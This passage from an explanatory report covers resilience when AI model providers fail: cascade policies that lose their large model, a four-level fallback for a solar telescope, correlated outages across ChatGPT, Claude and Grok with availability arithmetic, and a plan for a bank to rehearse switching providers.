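| Coverage | 99.5–99.9% | 99.1–99.9% |
| Failure rate | 0.3–1.2% | 0.2–60.8% |

The policy with the lowest score never calls the large model, so losing that model could not lower its score. The policy that normally scored best fell from 0.72 to at most 0.66, a loss of at least 5.5 points. That exceeds the five-point non-inferiority margin the paper uses to compare policies.

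Coverage, the share of requests that got any answer, hardly changed, so staff who watched only coverage would have thought the service was healthy. The failure rate, the share of requests in which a call failed or exceeded its budget, reached 61% for one policy. That rate overstates the damage, because many of those users still got an answer from the small model, and some of the answers were right. The task score measures the damage directly, but a live service rarely has one because nobody knows the right answers yet.

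An organisation can estimate the damage beforehand by testing the small model on the requests it normally passes on. These are the harder ones, so the loss is concentrated there. In a smaller test by Hu and colleagues with 128 questions, two cascades each tried to call the large model on 89. Without it, they got 27 questions right instead of 41. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points over all the questions and by 16 points on those 89.

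In that smaller test, both cascades fell exactly to the small model's level. In the larger test, at least one policy stayed well above that level, at 0.66, for unclear reasons. The larger test may therefore overstate performance after a complete loss of the large model.

### Four levels of fallback at a solar telescope

A service can also have several fallbacks in a fixed order. Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JW-ASTClaw*, describe one for a solar telescope at Ganyu, on the Chinese coast, which belongs to a national network for monitoring space weather. An AI model decides how to observe, using reports from three software agents that watch the image quality, the clouds and the Sun's active regions. Field stations like this can lose their network connection, so the system has four levels:

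| Level | Who or what decides | When it takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A remote model, MiniMax M2.7 | Normal operation |
| 1 | A local model, Qwen3.6-27B | The remote model fails three checks in a row |
| 2 | The telescope's older fixed rules | The local model fails too |
| 3 | People | Last resort |

Level 1 exists only as a design. The station was still waiting for the graphics hardware, so nobody had benchmarked the local model on site, while the older control system had already run the telescope for two and a half years. Putting the local model ahead of the rules assumes that it makes better decisions. Until a test confirms this, going straight to the rules would be safer. The test matters more because Tong and colleagues plan to cut the finished system off from outside networks and run it on this same local model, which would then be the primary model rather than a fallback.

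They argue that the telescope can never become less capable than it was under the old automation, because separate checks reject any command that breaks a safety limit. Those checks protect the equipment, but a safe command can still be a poor choice, such as staying in routine mode while a flare begins.

The trigger is precise enough to test. Each check waits up to five seconds for the remote model, and after three failures in a row the system changes level in under a minute. It records the time of every change. But the trigger only detects when the model doesn't answer, so it would miss a decline in the quality of the answers.

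The rule for returning to the remote model is too lenient, since it requires only one successful call. Suppose that in a partial outage each call independently fails half the time. On average, it takes 14 calls to get three failures in a row but only two to get one success, so the telescope would rely on the faulty connection about seven-eighths of the time. In a task of many steps, each change of model could also lose history or repeat an action.

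### Providers that fail together

Outages now happen often enough to plan for. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports figures that the network-testing company Ookla drew from Downdetector, where users report faults. Ookla counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

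The increase probably overstates how much reliability declined. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 disruption days, and the other three services accounted for 12. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, which lowered its median, so later growth in users alone could push its reports over the threshold more often.

These figures don't show how often rival services fail at the same time. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026), written during the outages of 3 September, describes it as unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all to go down at once. According to *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026), Anthropic blamed an infrastructure fault and OpenAI a routing error, while Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Nobody has confirmed a common cause.

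The failures could still be connected. SpaceXAI, which supplies computing capacity to Anthropic, apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced the deal, and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that it covers all the capacity of one data centre, Colossus 1. Claude and Grok may therefore have depended on the same site. Some users also suspected that people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing is consistent with this, since OpenAI's routing error began 80 minutes after Anthropic first reported problems, but OpenAI hasn't given overload as the cause.

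Shared causes matter a great deal to the arithmetic of a second provider. A service that is available 99% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. If two such services fail independently, both are down for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, so at least one is available 99.99% of the time. More generally, let c be the share of the incumbent's downtime in which the substitute is down as well. The combined availability is

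$$A = 1 - 0.01\,c$$

| Share of the incumbent's downtime that the substitute shares | Combined availability | Hours a year without either |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 99.99% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 99.9% | 9 |
| 50% | 99.5% | 44 |
| 100% | 99% | 88 |

If the second provider is also down for 10% of the incumbent's downtime, adding it still cuts the hours without service from 88 to 9 a year, but that is ten times as many as if the two failed independently. A failed switch has the same effect as a shared outage. If the substitute is always available but the switch fails in one outage out of ten and stays broken throughout, the service is again down for 9 hours a year, an availability of 99.9%. An organisation that has never practised the switch might therefore gain more from rehearsing it than from finding a more reliable second provider.

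Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that companies should map their dependencies down to the infrastructure beneath their AI providers. They can ask each provider which cloud companies and data centres its models run on, though the answer may be incomplete. A set of fixed rules, or a model running on the organisation's own machines, shares fewer causes of failure with a provider's model.

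### Rehearsing the switch

Shelby doesn't regard a fallback that nobody has exercised as a control. The invented bank, whose model sorts 2,000 fraud alerts a night, could exercise its fallback on a quiet night, with staff ready to hold payments if something goes wrong:

1. At 3 a.m., with 1,000 alerts left, block the connection to the incumbent. On other nights, make the incumbent answer slowly or refuse every second request, since many outages are partial.
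2. Measure the time from the first failed request to the first usable answer from the substitute.
3. Examine every alert that was in progress at the switch, looking for lost history and for payments with two decisions or none.
4. Slip old frauds into the queue before, during and after the switch, and compare the shares that the system escalates.
5. Restore the incumbent and repeat the third step.

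An automatic switch that takes a minute barely reduces the time left before the 6 a.m. deadline. If the bank has to wake someone to approve the switch and that takes 40 minutes, the substitute has 8.4 seconds per alert instead of 10.8. A substitute that needs 10 seconds per alert would then finish late unless it handled several alerts at once.

One successful rehearsal proves little, because a switch that fails one time in five would usually pass it. To show with 95% confidence that the switch works at least nine times out of ten, the bank needs 29 successes in a row. It can run most of these rehearsals on a copy of its system with old alerts and keep the live ones for problems that wouldn't appear on a copy, such as the provider's real rate limit.

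The logs have to include failed calls, because omitting them could make a night with many failures look normal. When Hu and colleagues deliberately corrupted the logs of their routing tests, the policy judged to be better changed in 784 of 2,304 comparisons.

The bank should wait before it returns to the incumbent. On 3 September, OpenAI fixed its routing error within about half an hour, but Xinhua reports that a second period of errors followed. The bank might require half an hour without faults, then send the incumbent a tenth of the alerts. It should also retest the incumbent on the old frauds, since a provider can change a model while it is unavailable, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The substitute should finish the cases it has started, so that each case switches models only once. After switching back, a medical practice could have the incumbent reread every summary the substitute cleared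 and have a doctor review any patient the incumbent flags.

A new version of either model is a reason to retest. So is a change to the prompt, the tools or the format that other software expects, or a longer task, a different mix of cases or a lower rate limit. Changes to the infrastructure the models run on matter too. After Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, an organisation that kept Grok as its fallback for Claude had reason to check whether the two now shared a data centre, even if neither had changed.

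The bank could run a few dozen known cases through the substitute every day to catch unannounced changes, and repeat the full rehearsal every three months. A real outage should also prompt a retest. The bank can save the alerts that were mishandled during the outage and use them in the next rehearsal.
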